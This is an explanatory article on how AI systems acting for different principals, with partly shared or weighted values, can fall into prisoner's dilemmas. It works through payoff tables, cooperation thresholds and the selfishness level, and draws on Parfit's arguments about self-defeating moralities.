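# Prisoner's dilemmas among AI systems with compromise values: why partly shared values can leave everyone worse off

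## What a compromise value specification is, and what "worse off" means

A compromise value specification is a goal for an AI system that combines what several parties want, with a weight on each. The parties might be two people, two firms or two states, each with an AI system acting for it. The combined goal is meant to keep the systems from fighting by giving each some stake in the other's success. The subject draws on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and on research into how many AI systems behave in the same environment. Its main question is how much partly shared goals help the parties, and whether they can harm them.

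Most work on AI safety tries to make a single system do what its own user or developer wants. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that success at this would not be enough, because systems that faithfully serve users with diverging interests can still come into conflict. For example, two perfectly loyal negotiators can wreck a deal that both their clients needed. A natural response is to make each system a little less one-sided.

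### Two companies and one aquifer

Suppose two farming companies pump water from the same aquifer, and each has put an AI system in charge of its wells. Each company is a principal, meaning the person, firm or state on whose behalf an AI system acts. The term comes from economics, and some writers use it more broadly. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026), for example, allows it to cover people whom a system merely affects. The narrower sense is more useful here because the problem is what a system owes to people it does not act for.

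For the coming season, each system must either keep to a modest quota (cooperate) or pump at full capacity (defect). The two choose at the same time, without a binding contract, and their choices won't affect later seasons. Each cell lists company 1's result first, then company 2's.

| | System 2 cooperates | System 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **System 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **System 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

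The numbers come from each company's utility function, a numerical scale of how good each outcome is for it. They cover everything the company cares about, not just money, so if company 1 would feel bad about ruining its neighbour, the 4 already accounts for that. Students of game theory often miss this, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008) blames the textbook story, in which two arrested criminals decide whether to testify against each other. Most people have some sympathy for an accomplice, so the years in prison don't accurately measure their utilities. Yudkowsky offers a replacement in which humanity and a machine that values only paperclips compete for a substance that can cure a fatal disease or become paperclips. If both cooperate, two billion people are saved and the machine gains two paperclips; if both defect, one billion are saved and it gains one. If only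 humanity defects, three billion people are saved and the machine gains no paperclips; if only the machine defects, nobody is saved and it gains three. Hardly anyone feels sympathy for the machine, so these figures do reflect what each side cares about.

Suppose each system in the aquifer example maximises only its own company's utility. If system 2 cooperates, system 1 gets 3 by cooperating or 4 by defecting. If system 2 defects, system 1 gets 0 by cooperating or 1 by defecting. Defecting is therefore a dominant choice, meaning that it is better than the alternative whatever the other player does. The table is symmetric, so the same is true for system 2. Both systems pump at full capacity and each company gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both systems had cooperated. A game in which defecting is dominant for each player, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, is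 called a prisoner's dilemma.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual defection is one, since a system that switched to cooperating by itself would drop from 1 to 0. It is the only one in this table, because in every other cell at least one system can gain by switching, from 3 to 4 or from 0 to 1. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome is better for one party without being worse for another. The outcome 3, 3 is Pareto optimal. So are 4, 0 and 0, 4, because every other outcome is worse for the company that gets 4. The only Nash equilibrium, 1, 1, is also the only outcome that is not Pareto optimal, since both companies would be better off at 3, 3.

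In the research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) distinguishes two incentives to defect. "Greed" is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, here 4 − 3 = 1. "Fear" is what a player saves by defecting against a defector, here 1 − 0 = 1. In a prisoner's dilemma both amounts are positive. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses face, only greed is positive, because a driver does better to swerve if the other holds course. In the Stag Hunt, where two hunters can catch a stag together but only small game alone, only fear is positive. Neither of those games has a dominant choice, so a player's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Clifton notes that the prisoner's dilemma has long served as a model of arms races, in which both states would be better off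 disarmed but neither wants to disarm while its rival builds weapons.

### Mixing the two companies' values

Now somebody proposes that each system should also give weight to the other company. Write u1 and u2 for the utilities of the two principals, and let α be the weight on the other party, the share of a system's utility that comes from the other principal. System 1 then maximises

v1 = (1 − α)u1 + αu2

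and system 2 maximises the mirror image, v2 = (1 − α)u2 + αu1. At α = 0 there is no sharing, and at α = 1/2 each system weighs the two companies equally. A weighted sum is the usual form for such mixtures, for reasons that go back to a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi.

Putting the standard payoffs through these formulas gives a second table, which shows how the systems themselves rank the outcomes.

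| | System 2 cooperates | System 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **System 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 4α, 4 − 4α |
| **System 1 defects** | 4 − 4α, 4α | 1, 1 |

The payoffs in the two diagonal cells stay the same, because the companies do equally well there and it makes no difference how a system weights them. The payoffs in the other two cells move closer together. With α = 0.1, a system that defects against a cooperator gets 3.6 on its own scale while its company gets 4, and the cooperator gets 0.4 while its company gets nothing. With α = 1/2, both systems value each of these two outcomes at 2. They then agree on the value of every outcome and in effect share one goal, though agents that share a goal can still fail to act together, which Hammond and colleagues call miscoordination.

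One reader of Yudkowsky's post worked backwards from utilities to material payoffs. If each player weighs their own payoff twice as heavily as the other's (α = 1/3), a lone defector gets a utility of 5 and the victim 0 when their material payoffs are 10 and −5. With equal weights, no material payoffs can produce those utilities, because both players assign the same utility to every outcome. Knowing that a system gives weight to others is therefore not enough to tell which game it is in; one also has to work out the second table.

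A utility scale has no natural unit, since doubling every number on it changes neither the order of preferences nor any choice between gambles. But α combines two scales, so its meaning depends on the units of both. If company 2 reported its utilities in numbers ten times as large, a system with a nominal weight of one half on each company would effectively give company 2 ten elevenths of the total weight. In Yudkowsky's example, it is hard even to say what equal weight on lives and paperclips would mean. The aquifer table assumes the companies have already agreed that a gain of 1 counts the same for either, though this would be one of the first things real rivals argued about.

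### Where such mixtures come from

Several developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, though none writes u1 and u2 into a product. The practice has spread far enough that *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) offers guidance on writing them. Under some of these documents, a model should take account of people it does not work for. The aims of OpenAI's first Model Spec, presented in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), included helping developers and users and considering benefits and harms to "a broad range of stakeholders". OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the current version, dated 29 October 2026, as a reorganisation around core values. Of the five values, faithfulness to human intent is the foundation. Another is care, which, according to Newsroom America's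 *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), includes attending to the circumstances of those affected.

The corresponding document for Anthropic's Claude models, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), is closer to the aquifer case. It considers a deployment in which Claude negotiates for one person against a different AI agent negotiating for someone else. Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party", but "without representing their interests in the negotiation". More generally, the document distinguishes principals, whose instructions count and on whose behalf Claude acts, from third parties, whose interests should get some weight.

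The text gives no number for α, so the weight is open to interpretation. Concern for the other person's wellbeing suggests a weight above 0, and the refusal to represent that person's interests suggests one well short of 1/2. The honesty requirement is not a weight, because it restricts what a negotiator may do however much it values the other side's success. Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to balance its priorities by overall judgement, which a fixed formula can only approximate. But the formula does capture very well how two agents can share a specification and still have different goals, as v1 and v2 do. The constitution allows that the opposing agent may be another instance of Claude. The two instances would then have the same specification, word for word, but "my principal" would refer to a different person for each.

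Negotiation between states or firms is a second possible source. Clifton gives an example, following the political scientist Robert Powell, of two countries that dispute a territory worth d to each. The first would win a war with probability p, and war costs each side c. Fighting gives them pd − c and (1 − p)d − c on average. If they instead let a simulation they both trust decide who gets the territory, with the same odds, they get pd and (1 − p)d on average, so each saves c. With d = 10, p = 0.6 and c = 2, fighting gives them 4 and 2, while the simulation gives them 6 and 4. The saving gives rivals a reason to settle, and the unequal shares suggest why a settlement need not weigh them equally. Rivals often fail to settle because neither side can be sure that the other will keep to the terms. They might then try to write the settlement into their AI systems' goals, so that each system has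 a reason to respect it. That would be a compromise value specification set by treaty, and each side would need some way to check what goals the other's system really has.

Mixtures can also arise without bargaining. Developers commonly train models on many people's judgements about which of two answers is better, and a model trained this way learns some blend of those people's preferences. The weights depend on who the raters were and how the training combined their answers. LaCroix notes a growing body of work that uses social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, to make this blending more deliberate. Unlike with the mirror-image formulas, v1 and v2 would be identical if both farming companies used systems trained to serve the same pooled goal and neither company adjusted its own system afterwards. If each company then told its system to put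 the company first, the systems' goals would again overlap only in part.

### Worse than what, and by whose values

The claim that compromise values leave the parties "worse off" can mean two things. It can mean that some attainable outcome would have been better for each company, or that the companies do worse than they would have with no sharing at all (α = 0). Suppose the two companies adopt some small α and their systems still both pump at full capacity. Each company gets 1 but could have had 3, so both are worse off in the first sense. The compromise hasn't hurt them, though, because each would have had 1 without it.

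The standard table cannot make both companies worse off in this second sense. The two results in any cell add up to at least 2, so if one company gets less than 1, the other must get more than 1. Showing that sharing makes both parties worse off than no sharing requires a game with an outcome that is worse for both than the selfish one. It also requires knowing the selfish outcome, which is easy here because α = 0 leaves a single equilibrium, but harder in a game such as Chicken, which has several.

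Whether an outcome leaves everyone worse off also depends on whose values we use to measure it. The outcome 4, 0 is Pareto optimal for the companies, because any change would leave company 1 worse off. But two systems with α = 1/2 both value this outcome at 2 and mutual cooperation at 3, so it is Pareto inefficient by their values. The systems could truthfully report that they would both prefer a change, even though company 1 would object.

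If both principals prefer one outcome to another, then both systems do too for any α strictly between 0 and 1, since each v is a sum of u1 and u2 with positive weights. But an outcome that is worse for both systems may still be better for one of the principals. This can't happen in the symmetric table as long as the systems make the same choice, because u and v are equal on the diagonal. In games where the players' positions differ, a proof that both systems are worse off by their own values doesn't show that both principals are worse off, so that has to be checked against u1 and u2.

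## How one shared value and two private values produce a prisoner's dilemma

The two farming companies had no goal in common until the weight α gave each system a stake in the other's results. Goals can also overlap because they include the same good. A good that all the systems care about is a shared value, and a good that only one cares about is a private value. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) give an example in which two agents neglect a good that they both value highly.

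### Two charitable funds

Two charitable funds, each managed by an AI system, have $10,000 apiece left to give away. Both value work against global warming at 2 units of utility per dollar, whichever fund pays for it. Fund 1 also values cleaner streets in Town 1 at 3 per dollar, and fund 2 values cleaner streets in Town 2 at 3 per dollar. Neither cares about the other's town. This is the last of their money, so neither can reward or punish the other later.

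If both give to climate work, it receives $20,000 and each fund gets 2 × 20,000 = 40,000. If both pay for local streets, each gets 3 × 10,000 = 30,000. If fund 1 pays for streets while fund 2 gives to climate work, fund 1 gets 30,000 from its streets and another 20,000 from the climate work, for which it paid nothing. Fund 2 gets only the 20,000. In thousands, the results are:

| | Fund 2 gives to climate | Fund 2 gives locally |
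|---|---|---|
| **Fund 1 gives to climate** | 40, 40 | 20, 50 |
| **Fund 1 gives locally** | 50, 20 | 30, 30 |

Whatever fund 2 does, fund 1 gets 10 more by giving locally. It gets 30 rather than 20 if fund 2 also gives locally, and 50 rather than 40 if fund 2 doesn't. The same is true for fund 2. Both therefore clean their own streets and get 30 each, although they would get 40 each if neither did, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

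The gain from defecting is 10 in both columns because the utilities are additively separable, meaning that each is a sum of separate contributions from the two funds' actions. When fund 1 moves a dollar from climate work to streets, it loses 2 and gains 3, for a net gain of 1, while fund 2 loses 2. When both funds move a dollar, each gains 1 from its own move and loses 2 from the other's, for a net loss of 1. Repeated 10,000 times, that loss is the difference between 40 and 30. Splitting the money doesn't solve the problem, since a fund that gave half to each cause would still gain from every further dollar it moved to streets.

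The funds agree on how much climate work is worth, and neither has anything against the other's town, but each would rather the other paid for the climate work.

All this assumes that the funds' donors care about the climate. Suppose instead that they care only about streets, and that a developer gave the two AI managers the climate goal hoping to make them more cooperative. The managers would still face the table above, but the donors would get 30 each from mutual defection and nothing from mutual cooperation, so they would be glad if the managers failed to cooperate.

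### The condition for a dilemma

The example generalises easily. Let n systems have one unit of some resource each. A unit spent on the shared good is worth s to every system, while a unit spent on a private good is worth p to the system that spends it and nothing to the others. A system deciding alone compares p with s, so private spending is dominant when p is greater than s. If all of them spend privately, each gets p, and if all of them spend on the shared good, each gets ns. They face a prisoner's dilemma exactly when

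s < p < ns.

If p is below s, each system pays for the shared good voluntarily. If p is above ns, each spends privately, and all are better off that way. With two funds and s = 2, the dilemma arises whenever p is between 2 and 4. The funds have p = 3, so they face it.

The range widens as n grows. Ten funds with the same climate value would face a dilemma for any local project worth between 2 and 20 per dollar. With local streets still at 3, each of the ten would get 30, when it could have had 200 if they had all spent on climate. With a hundred funds, each could have had 2,000. Each fund still chooses streets because it counts only the 2 that its climate dollar returns to itself, and not the benefit to the others, which grows with every fund that joins.

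At s = 0, no value of p satisfies the condition. Each fund gets 30 from its own streets, and any other use of the money that helped one fund would hurt the other at least as much, so acting separately is already Pareto optimal. The next table keeps two funds with p = 3 and changes only how much they value climate work. Results are in thousands for each fund.

| Climate value per dollar (s) | If both give locally | If both give to climate | What the funds choose | Shortfall |
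|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | local | 0 |
| 1 | 30 | 20 | local | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 | local | 10 |
| 2.9 | 30 | 58 | local | 28 |
| 3.1 | 30 | 62 | climate | 0 |

As s rises from 0 to 2.9, the funds still get 30, while what they could get nearly doubles. The overlap therefore leaves them worse off than they could have been, but no worse off than if they shared nothing. The shortfall is largest just before it disappears. Someone gradually bringing two systems' values together might see no benefit for a long time and then a large one all at once, so a lack of early results would be a poor reason to give up.

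Like raising s, putting enough weight on the other fund's utility would make climate work the better choice. Conitzer and Oesterheld propose donations that are conditional on the other fund's, and programs that read each other's code, neither of which changes the funds' values.

### A small conflict that ruins a service

In the funds example, each fund values its private good more than the shared one, dollar for dollar. Conitzer and Oesterheld use a second game to show that agents who care mainly about the shared good can also leave everyone worse off. Two AI agents each provide one part of a service and choose its quality, a whole number from 0 to 7. The service's overall quality is the lower of the two numbers. Humanity, which isn't a player, cares only about overall quality. Each agent's utility is the overall quality plus a bonus, which is 4 if it chose the lower number, 2 if the two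 chose the same and 0 if it chose the higher.

An agent's best choice is to go one below the other agent, until there is nothing lower to choose:

| Other agent's quality | Utility from matching it | Utility from going one lower |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 + 2 = 9 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| 6 | 6 + 2 = 8 | 5 + 4 = 9 |
| 5 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| 4 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| 3 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
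| 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| 0 | 0 + 2 = 2 | not possible |

Suppose both agents plan to choose 7, which would give each of them 9. Agent 1 can get 10 by dropping to 6, which would leave agent 2 with 6. Agent 2's best response is 5, which gives it 9. Each agent's best response continues to be one below the other's choice, until agent 1 reaches 0. Agent 2 would get nothing by staying at 1, so it also drops to 0. Both agents choosing 0 is the only Nash equilibrium, and it leaves each agent with 2 and the service worthless.

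The agents choose at the same time, so this descent happens only in their reasoning. Choosing 7 is never best. If the other agent might choose 7 or 6, then 6 does better than 7 against those choices and equally well against anything lower. If the other agent will certainly choose 5 or less, matching the highest number it might choose is better than choosing 7. Two rational agents can therefore both rule out 7. Since 6 is then the highest number left, they can rule it out by the same argument, then 5, and so on until only 0 remains.

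This game isn't quite a prisoner's dilemma, because 0 is not a dominant choice. Against an agent that chooses 7, the best reply is 6. But each step down from 7 to 0 is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the agents could choose only 7 or 6. Both would get 9 if they both chose 7, and 8 if they both chose 6. If only one chose 6, it would get 10 and the other would get 6. The full game contains seven such dilemmas, and each lowers both agents' payoffs by 1, from 9 to 2 in total.

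The economist Kaushik Basu devised the original version, the Traveler's Dilemma, in 1994. Two travellers claim compensation for identical lost suitcases, naming any amount from 2 to 100. The airline pays both of them the lower amount, with a small bonus for the one who named it and a small penalty for the other. Since each gains by slightly undercutting the other, both should claim 2. Yet Basu reports in Scientific American's *The Traveler's Dilemma* that most people choose 100 or close to it. *Ten little treasures of game theory and ten intuitive contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001) found that people's behaviour in a range of one-shot games fitted the Nash equilibrium in one version and departed widely from it when the payoffs changed. So the equilibrium is a doubtful predictor of what people would do. Conitzer and Oesterheld expect machines to do worse than people, since typical learning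 algorithms that consider only the learner's own utility would converge to zero quality.

They also offer a second reading of the game, in which each agent is perfectly aligned with a different part of humanity and the two parts have slightly conflicting aims. Overall quality is the shared value and the bonus is a private one. As with the funds, the shared value does no harm compared with having none, but it also does no good, because agents that cared only about the bonus would also both choose 0 and get 2 each.

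### Whether the agents are "almost perfectly aligned"

"Almost perfectly aligned" overstates how closely these agents' values match. Conitzer and Oesterheld use the phrase because the two agents' utilities and the overall quality are at most 4 apart in every cell of the payoff table. But quality runs only from 0 to 7, so a gap of 4 is more than half the scale. Across the 64 possible outcomes, counted equally, each agent's utility has a correlation of about 0.71 with overall quality, but the two agents' utilities are almost uncorrelated with each other (about 0.004).

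The description fits larger versions of the game much better. Conitzer's talk slides, *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, use qualities from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, with a bonus of 22. The agents' utilities are now correlated at about 0.72, but the only equilibrium is still a quality of 0. An agent that goes one step lower loses 10 in quality, but its bonus rises from 11 to 22, so it still gains 1.

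An agent gains by undercutting whenever half the bonus is larger than one step in quality. This holds however long the scale is, so the bonus can be an arbitrarily small fraction of it. With qualities from 0 to 100 in steps of 1 and a bonus of 3, the correlation between the agents is above 0.99, and they still end up at quality 0. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that adding more levels of quality brings the alignment arbitrarily close to perfect. That phrase overstates the alignment in their printed example, but their general point holds.

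A slight misalignment doesn't always produce a dilemma, though. With steps of 1 and a bonus of 1.5, an agent that undercut the other would lose 1 in quality and gain only 0.75. Matching the other agent would then be best at every level, so 7, 7 would be an equilibrium, as would every worse match.

The closeness of two agents' payoffs is a poor measure of their alignment, because each agent chooses by comparing its own payoffs across its options. If both agents are at 7 and one drops to 6, that agent's payoff rises by 1, the other's falls by 3 and humanity's falls by 1. The agents rate most outcomes similarly on a long scale, but they have opposite interests in the one change that either can make alone. A developer who asked each agent to rate finished services would find almost complete agreement but learn very little about what the agents would do.

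### People who share a morality

The agents so far have had different goals, but Parfit (1984) argues in *Reasons and Persons* that even people who all accept the same morality and follow it perfectly can defeat its aims. Ordinary morality gives us special duties to people such as our own children, clients and fellow citizens. When everyone gives priority to the people they have special duties to, all of these people can end up worse off.

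In Parfit's simplest case, two parents cannot communicate. Each can save their own child from some harm or save the other's child from a somewhat greater harm. Parfit gives no figures, but suppose the harms are 2 and 3. Whatever the other parent does, a parent who saves their own child spares that child the harm of 2. If both parents do this, each child suffers the harm of 3. If each parent had saved the other's child, each child would have suffered only the harm of 2.

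Neither parent is selfish. Parfit says the problem comes from giving priority, and "it makes no difference whether this is given to oneself or others". He imagines the two prisoners in the textbook story leaving the choice to their lawyers. If each lawyer puts their own client first, both clients do worse than if neither had. AI systems that act for different principals, such as two instances of Claude on opposite sides of a negotiation, are in much the same position as the lawyers.

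Parfit calls a theory agent-relative if it gives different people different aims. Such a theory can be self-defeating when the success of each person's aims depends partly on what others do and nobody's choice affects anyone else's. Almeida (1999) points out in *Too Much (And Not Enough) of a Good Thing* that even pure altruists, who give no weight to their own interests, have agent-relative aims. Suppose two of them can each either keep a benefit worth 3 or give the other a benefit worth 2. Both will give, so each will see the other end up with 2 instead of the 3 they would have had if both had kept.

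Cases with many people are more common. Parfit describes poor fishermen whose stocks are declining. Each can feed his children slightly better by not limiting his catch, whatever the others do, but if nobody limits his catch, all the children are much worse fed than if everyone did. Parfit revises the morality for such cases. Ideally, everyone should do what best achieves the aims of each, so all the fishermen should limit their catch. Since some people won't contribute in this way, he adds that each person ought to contribute if they believe that at least k people will, where k is the smallest number of contributors that leaves each contributor's own children better off than if nobody had contributed.

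To see how k works, suppose there are ten charitable funds with $10,000 each, and each values climate work at 2 per dollar and its own local streets at 9. In thousands, each fund gets 90 if none gives to climate work. Four contributors would get 80 each and five would get 100, so k is 5. But when five contribute, the funds that give locally get 190, and a contributor that left would get 170. A fund concerned with its own results would therefore leave even a scheme that benefits it, which is why Parfit thinks a moral rule is also needed.

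He argues for the revision on the grounds that morality is about how we should all act, so it has to succeed when everyone follows it. Pure self-interest also fails collectively in a prisoner's dilemma, but it was only ever a theory of what is best for each individual. Hammerton (2020), in *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat*, defends the revised rules against the charge that they are ad hoc. He argues that they can be justified as correcting the mistake of judging acts one at a time and neglecting their combined effects.

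Other philosophers doubt that ordinary morality ever had this fault. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, reports Arthur Kuflik's argument that ordinary morality already requires the fishermen to try to organise a limit, and condemns as unfair anyone who overfishes while enough others hold back. Parfit accepted this. Adams also questions why a morality should be faulted because perfect obedience to another code would have better results, when nobody expects perfect obedience to either. He thinks a more serious criticism would be that teaching a code publicly had worse results than teaching an alternative that people could actually adopt.

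Published specifications for AI models seem more open to that criticism than ordinary morality, because a developer chooses the text, trains very many copies on it, and can change it if the copies do badly together. Parfit's practical rule is harder to apply between systems from different developers, because each system would need good reason to believe that enough of the others follow it too. His argument also covers only cases in which everyone's principal would do better, and Adams suspects that these are a minority. When a buyer's agent and a seller's agent haggle over a price, one principal gains what the other loses, so Parfit's argument gives neither agent a reason to stop putting its own side first.

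## How much weight on the other party removes the dilemma

In the aquifer game, a system can favour its own company by almost three to one and still have no reason to pump at full capacity. This ratio comes from a short calculation that works for any symmetric two-player dilemma.

### The two thresholds

Game theorists use four letters for the payoffs. A player who defects alone gets T, the temptation, and the other player gets S, the sucker's payoff. Each player gets R, the reward, if both cooperate and P, the punishment, if both defect. In a prisoner's dilemma T > R > P > S, and in the aquifer game T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

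Suppose system 2 cooperates. If system 1 does too, both companies get R, so system 1's utility is R whatever its weight α on the other company. If it defects, its company gets T and the other gets S, so its utility is (1 − α)T + αS. Cooperation is at least as good when R ≥ (1 − α)T + αS, which rearranges to

α ≥ (T − R)/(T − S).

Now suppose system 2 defects. Cooperating gives system 1 a utility of (1 − α)S + αT, and defecting gives it P. Cooperation is at least as good when

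α ≥ (P − S)/(T − S).

The numerators are the amounts that Clifton calls greed and fear. The denominator, T − S, is the sum of what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, T − R, and what the cooperator loses, R − S. The greed threshold is therefore the defector's gain as a share of that sum. Similarly, the fear threshold is what a lone cooperator gives up as a share of that loss plus the other player's gain.

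In the aquifer game both thresholds are 1/4. Against a cooperator, a system with α = 0.2 gets 3.2 on its own scale by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so it defects. At α = 0.3, defecting gives only 2.8, so it cooperates. Against a defector, defecting gives 1, while cooperating gives 0.8 at α = 0.2 and 1.2 at α = 0.3, so the system makes the same choices. Defection is therefore dominant below 1/4, where each company gets 1, as with no sharing, and cooperation is dominant above 1/4, where each gets 3.

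Other dilemmas require more weight on the other party. In CORE Econ's *Social preferences*, a section of an open economics textbook, two farmers choose whether to use a toxic pesticide, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1. A diagram shows that enough altruism makes the harmless method dominant. If each farmer maximizes a weighted average of the two payoffs, the threshold is a weight of 1/3 on the other's payoff.

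The two thresholds are equal whenever T + S = R + P, as in all additively separable dilemmas. If cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other's by b, both thresholds are c/(b + c). In the aquifer game, c is 1 and b is 3, so the threshold is 1/4. For the two charitable funds, c is 1 and b is 2 per dollar, so each would need a weight of 1/3 on the other's utility. If they valued climate work at 2.9 per dollar instead of 2, a weight of 1/30 would be enough. A larger shared value may therefore change nothing by itself but still make a small amount of altruism sufficient.

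### Chicken and the Stag Hunt in between

When the thresholds differ, weights between them pass one but not the other. Two small changes to the aquifer game each show one way this can happen. In the first, a company that overpumps alone gets 5 instead of 4. In the second, mutual overpumping does less damage, so each company gets 2 from it instead of 1.

| Version | T, R, P, S | Greed threshold | Fear threshold | Game between the thresholds |
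|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | none |
| More to gain by overpumping alone | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2/5 | 1/5 | Chicken |
| Less damage if both overpump | 4, 3, 2, 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | Stag Hunt |

Under the first change with α = 0.3, each system would rather defect against a cooperator (3.5 against 3) but cooperate with a defector (1.5 against 1). The game is then Chicken, which has one equilibrium in which system 1 overpumps and system 2 holds back, and another with the roles reversed. In both, one company gets 5 and the other gets nothing, whereas each would have got 1 if both systems had been selfish. The system that holds back does well by its own values, because it also counts the other company's 5, but the compromise leaves its own company worse off.

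The systems might also fail to settle on who gives way. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each cooperates half the time, so both overpump in a quarter of cases. Each company then gets 2.25 on average, which is more than the 1 it gets when both overpump but less than the 3 it gets when both cooperate.

Under the second change with α = 0.4, the game is a Stag Hunt, because each system prefers to cooperate with a cooperator (3 against 2.4) and to defect against a defector (2 against 1.6). Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but so is mutual defection, and a system will defect to protect itself if it doubts that the other will cooperate. In this version, cooperating is better only if the other system's probability of cooperating is above 2 − 4α. This threshold is 80% at α = 0.3 and 40% at α = 0.4, and it reaches zero at α = 1/2. More weight helps throughout this range because it makes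 cooperation less risky even before cooperation becomes dominant.

The thresholds can also exceed 1/2. If T = 7 and the other payoffs are as in the original, the greed threshold is 4/7. But the companies then get 7 in total when one defects and only 6 when neither does, so it isn't clear that they should aim for mutual cooperation. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) excludes such cases by requiring 2R > T + S in its definition of a social dilemma, which keeps the greed threshold below 1/2.

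### The selfishness level

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, measure the same thing using total welfare, the sum of all players' payoffs. They add λ times total welfare to each player's own payoff. The selfishness level of a game is the smallest λ at which an outcome with the highest total welfare becomes a Nash equilibrium.

In the aquifer game, a system that cooperates with a cooperator gets 3 + 6λ, and one that defects gets 4 + 4λ. Cooperation is at least as good once λ reaches 1/2. To convert this to α, note that player 1's adjusted payoff, u1 + λ(u1 + u2), puts a weight of 1 + λ on u1 and λ on u2. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives

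α = λ/(1 + 2λ),

so a selfishness level of 1/2 is the same as α = 1/4. However large λ becomes, α stays below 1/2.

Apt and Schäfer also prove a simpler way to calculate the selfishness level when a game has only one best outcome. For each way a player could profitably abandon that outcome, the player's gain is divided by the resulting fall in total welfare. The largest such ratio is the selfishness level. In the aquifer game, the defector gains 1 while the total falls from 6 to 4, so the ratio is 1/2.

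The measure extends to many players. In a public goods game, each of n players decides how much of a budget to put into a common pot. An organiser multiplies the pot by m and divides it equally among everyone, contributors or not. If m is greater than 1 but less than n, everyone does best by keeping their own money, though all would be better off if everyone contributed everything. The selfishness level is (1 − m/n)/(m − 1), which gives these values:

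| Number of players | Pot multiplied by 1.5 | Pot multiplied by 2 | Pot multiplied by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 1.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 1.97 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

The level rises with the number of players, because a contributor gets back a smaller part of each dollar, and falls as the multiplier on the pot increases. Apt and Schäfer note that experimental economists have seen the temptation to free-ride change in both ways. With a multiplier of 2 and 100 players, each player must value every other player's payoff about half as much as its own to remove the dilemma.

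More players do not always make cooperation harder, though. In the charitable funds example, a dollar spent on climate work is worth 2 to every fund, however many there are. The selfishness level is 1 with two funds but only 1/17 with ten, because giving a dollar to climate work leaves the giver worse off by 1 and the other nine better off by a total of 18. To remove the dilemma, each of the ten funds would need to value every other fund's utility at only 1/18 of its own. Adding funds widens the range of local projects that create a dilemma, but it also lowers the weight each fund must put on every other fund to remove it.

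For some games the selfishness level is infinite, including a version of the tragedy of the commons in which each player chooses what fraction of a resource to take, and the yield per unit falls as the total taken rises. Total welfare is highest when the players together take half the resource. If two players take a quarter each and one then takes an extra 0.01, that player gains 0.0024 and total welfare falls by 0.0001, a ratio of 24. With an extra 0.001 the ratio is 249, and it grows without limit as the extra amount shrinks toward zero. So however large a share of total welfare the players receive, each still gains by taking slightly more.

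Partial weight on the other player can help considerably even when the level is infinite. Two selfish players each take a third of the resource and get 0.111 in the only equilibrium with a positive payoff. With α = 1/4, each takes 0.3 and gets 0.120. With equal weights, they can each take a quarter and get 0.125, the best possible equal result. A weight of 1/4 recovers almost two thirds of what selfishness loses. Real wells can pump at many rates, so companies sharing an aquifer might see gradual improvement as the weight rises, rather than the sudden jump in the two-choice table.

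A low selfishness level can also be misleading, because the definition requires only that some equilibrium be best. In the Traveler's Dilemma with a bonus and penalty of 2, the selfishness level is 1/2, so α = 1/4 makes it an equilibrium for both travellers to claim 100. But every other matching pair of claims is also an equilibrium at that α, including the worst, where both claim 2. Both claiming 2 remains an equilibrium for any α below 1/2, because a traveller who alone claims more loses more than they value the other's gain.

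### The least reward that players must exchange

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, set a stricter standard. They count a dilemma as resolved only when cooperation is dominant, so that no player has to guess what the others will do. Before the game, players sign a binding contract under which each keeps a fraction of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The largest fraction they can keep while still resolving the dilemma is the game's "symmetrical self-interest level".

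With two players, the fraction of rewards that players give away corresponds to α. In the standard dilemma, with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, players can keep up to 3/4 of their rewards, which again gives α = 1/4. In the versions of Chicken and the Stag Hunt that Willis and colleagues use, players can keep up to 2/3. The two limits happen to be equal, even though the contract has to remove greed in Chicken and fear in the Stag Hunt.

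Under the contract, each company receives part of the other's profits, whereas a compromise value specification changes only the systems' goals and lets each company keep what it earns. Willis and colleagues prefer contracts because a self-interested party may have no reason to adopt altruistic goals, but can profit from giving others a stake in its success. But a player in Chicken who expects the other to give way can get 4 by defecting, so it has no reason to sign a contract that would leave it with 3. The contract also requires a currency that all players value equally.

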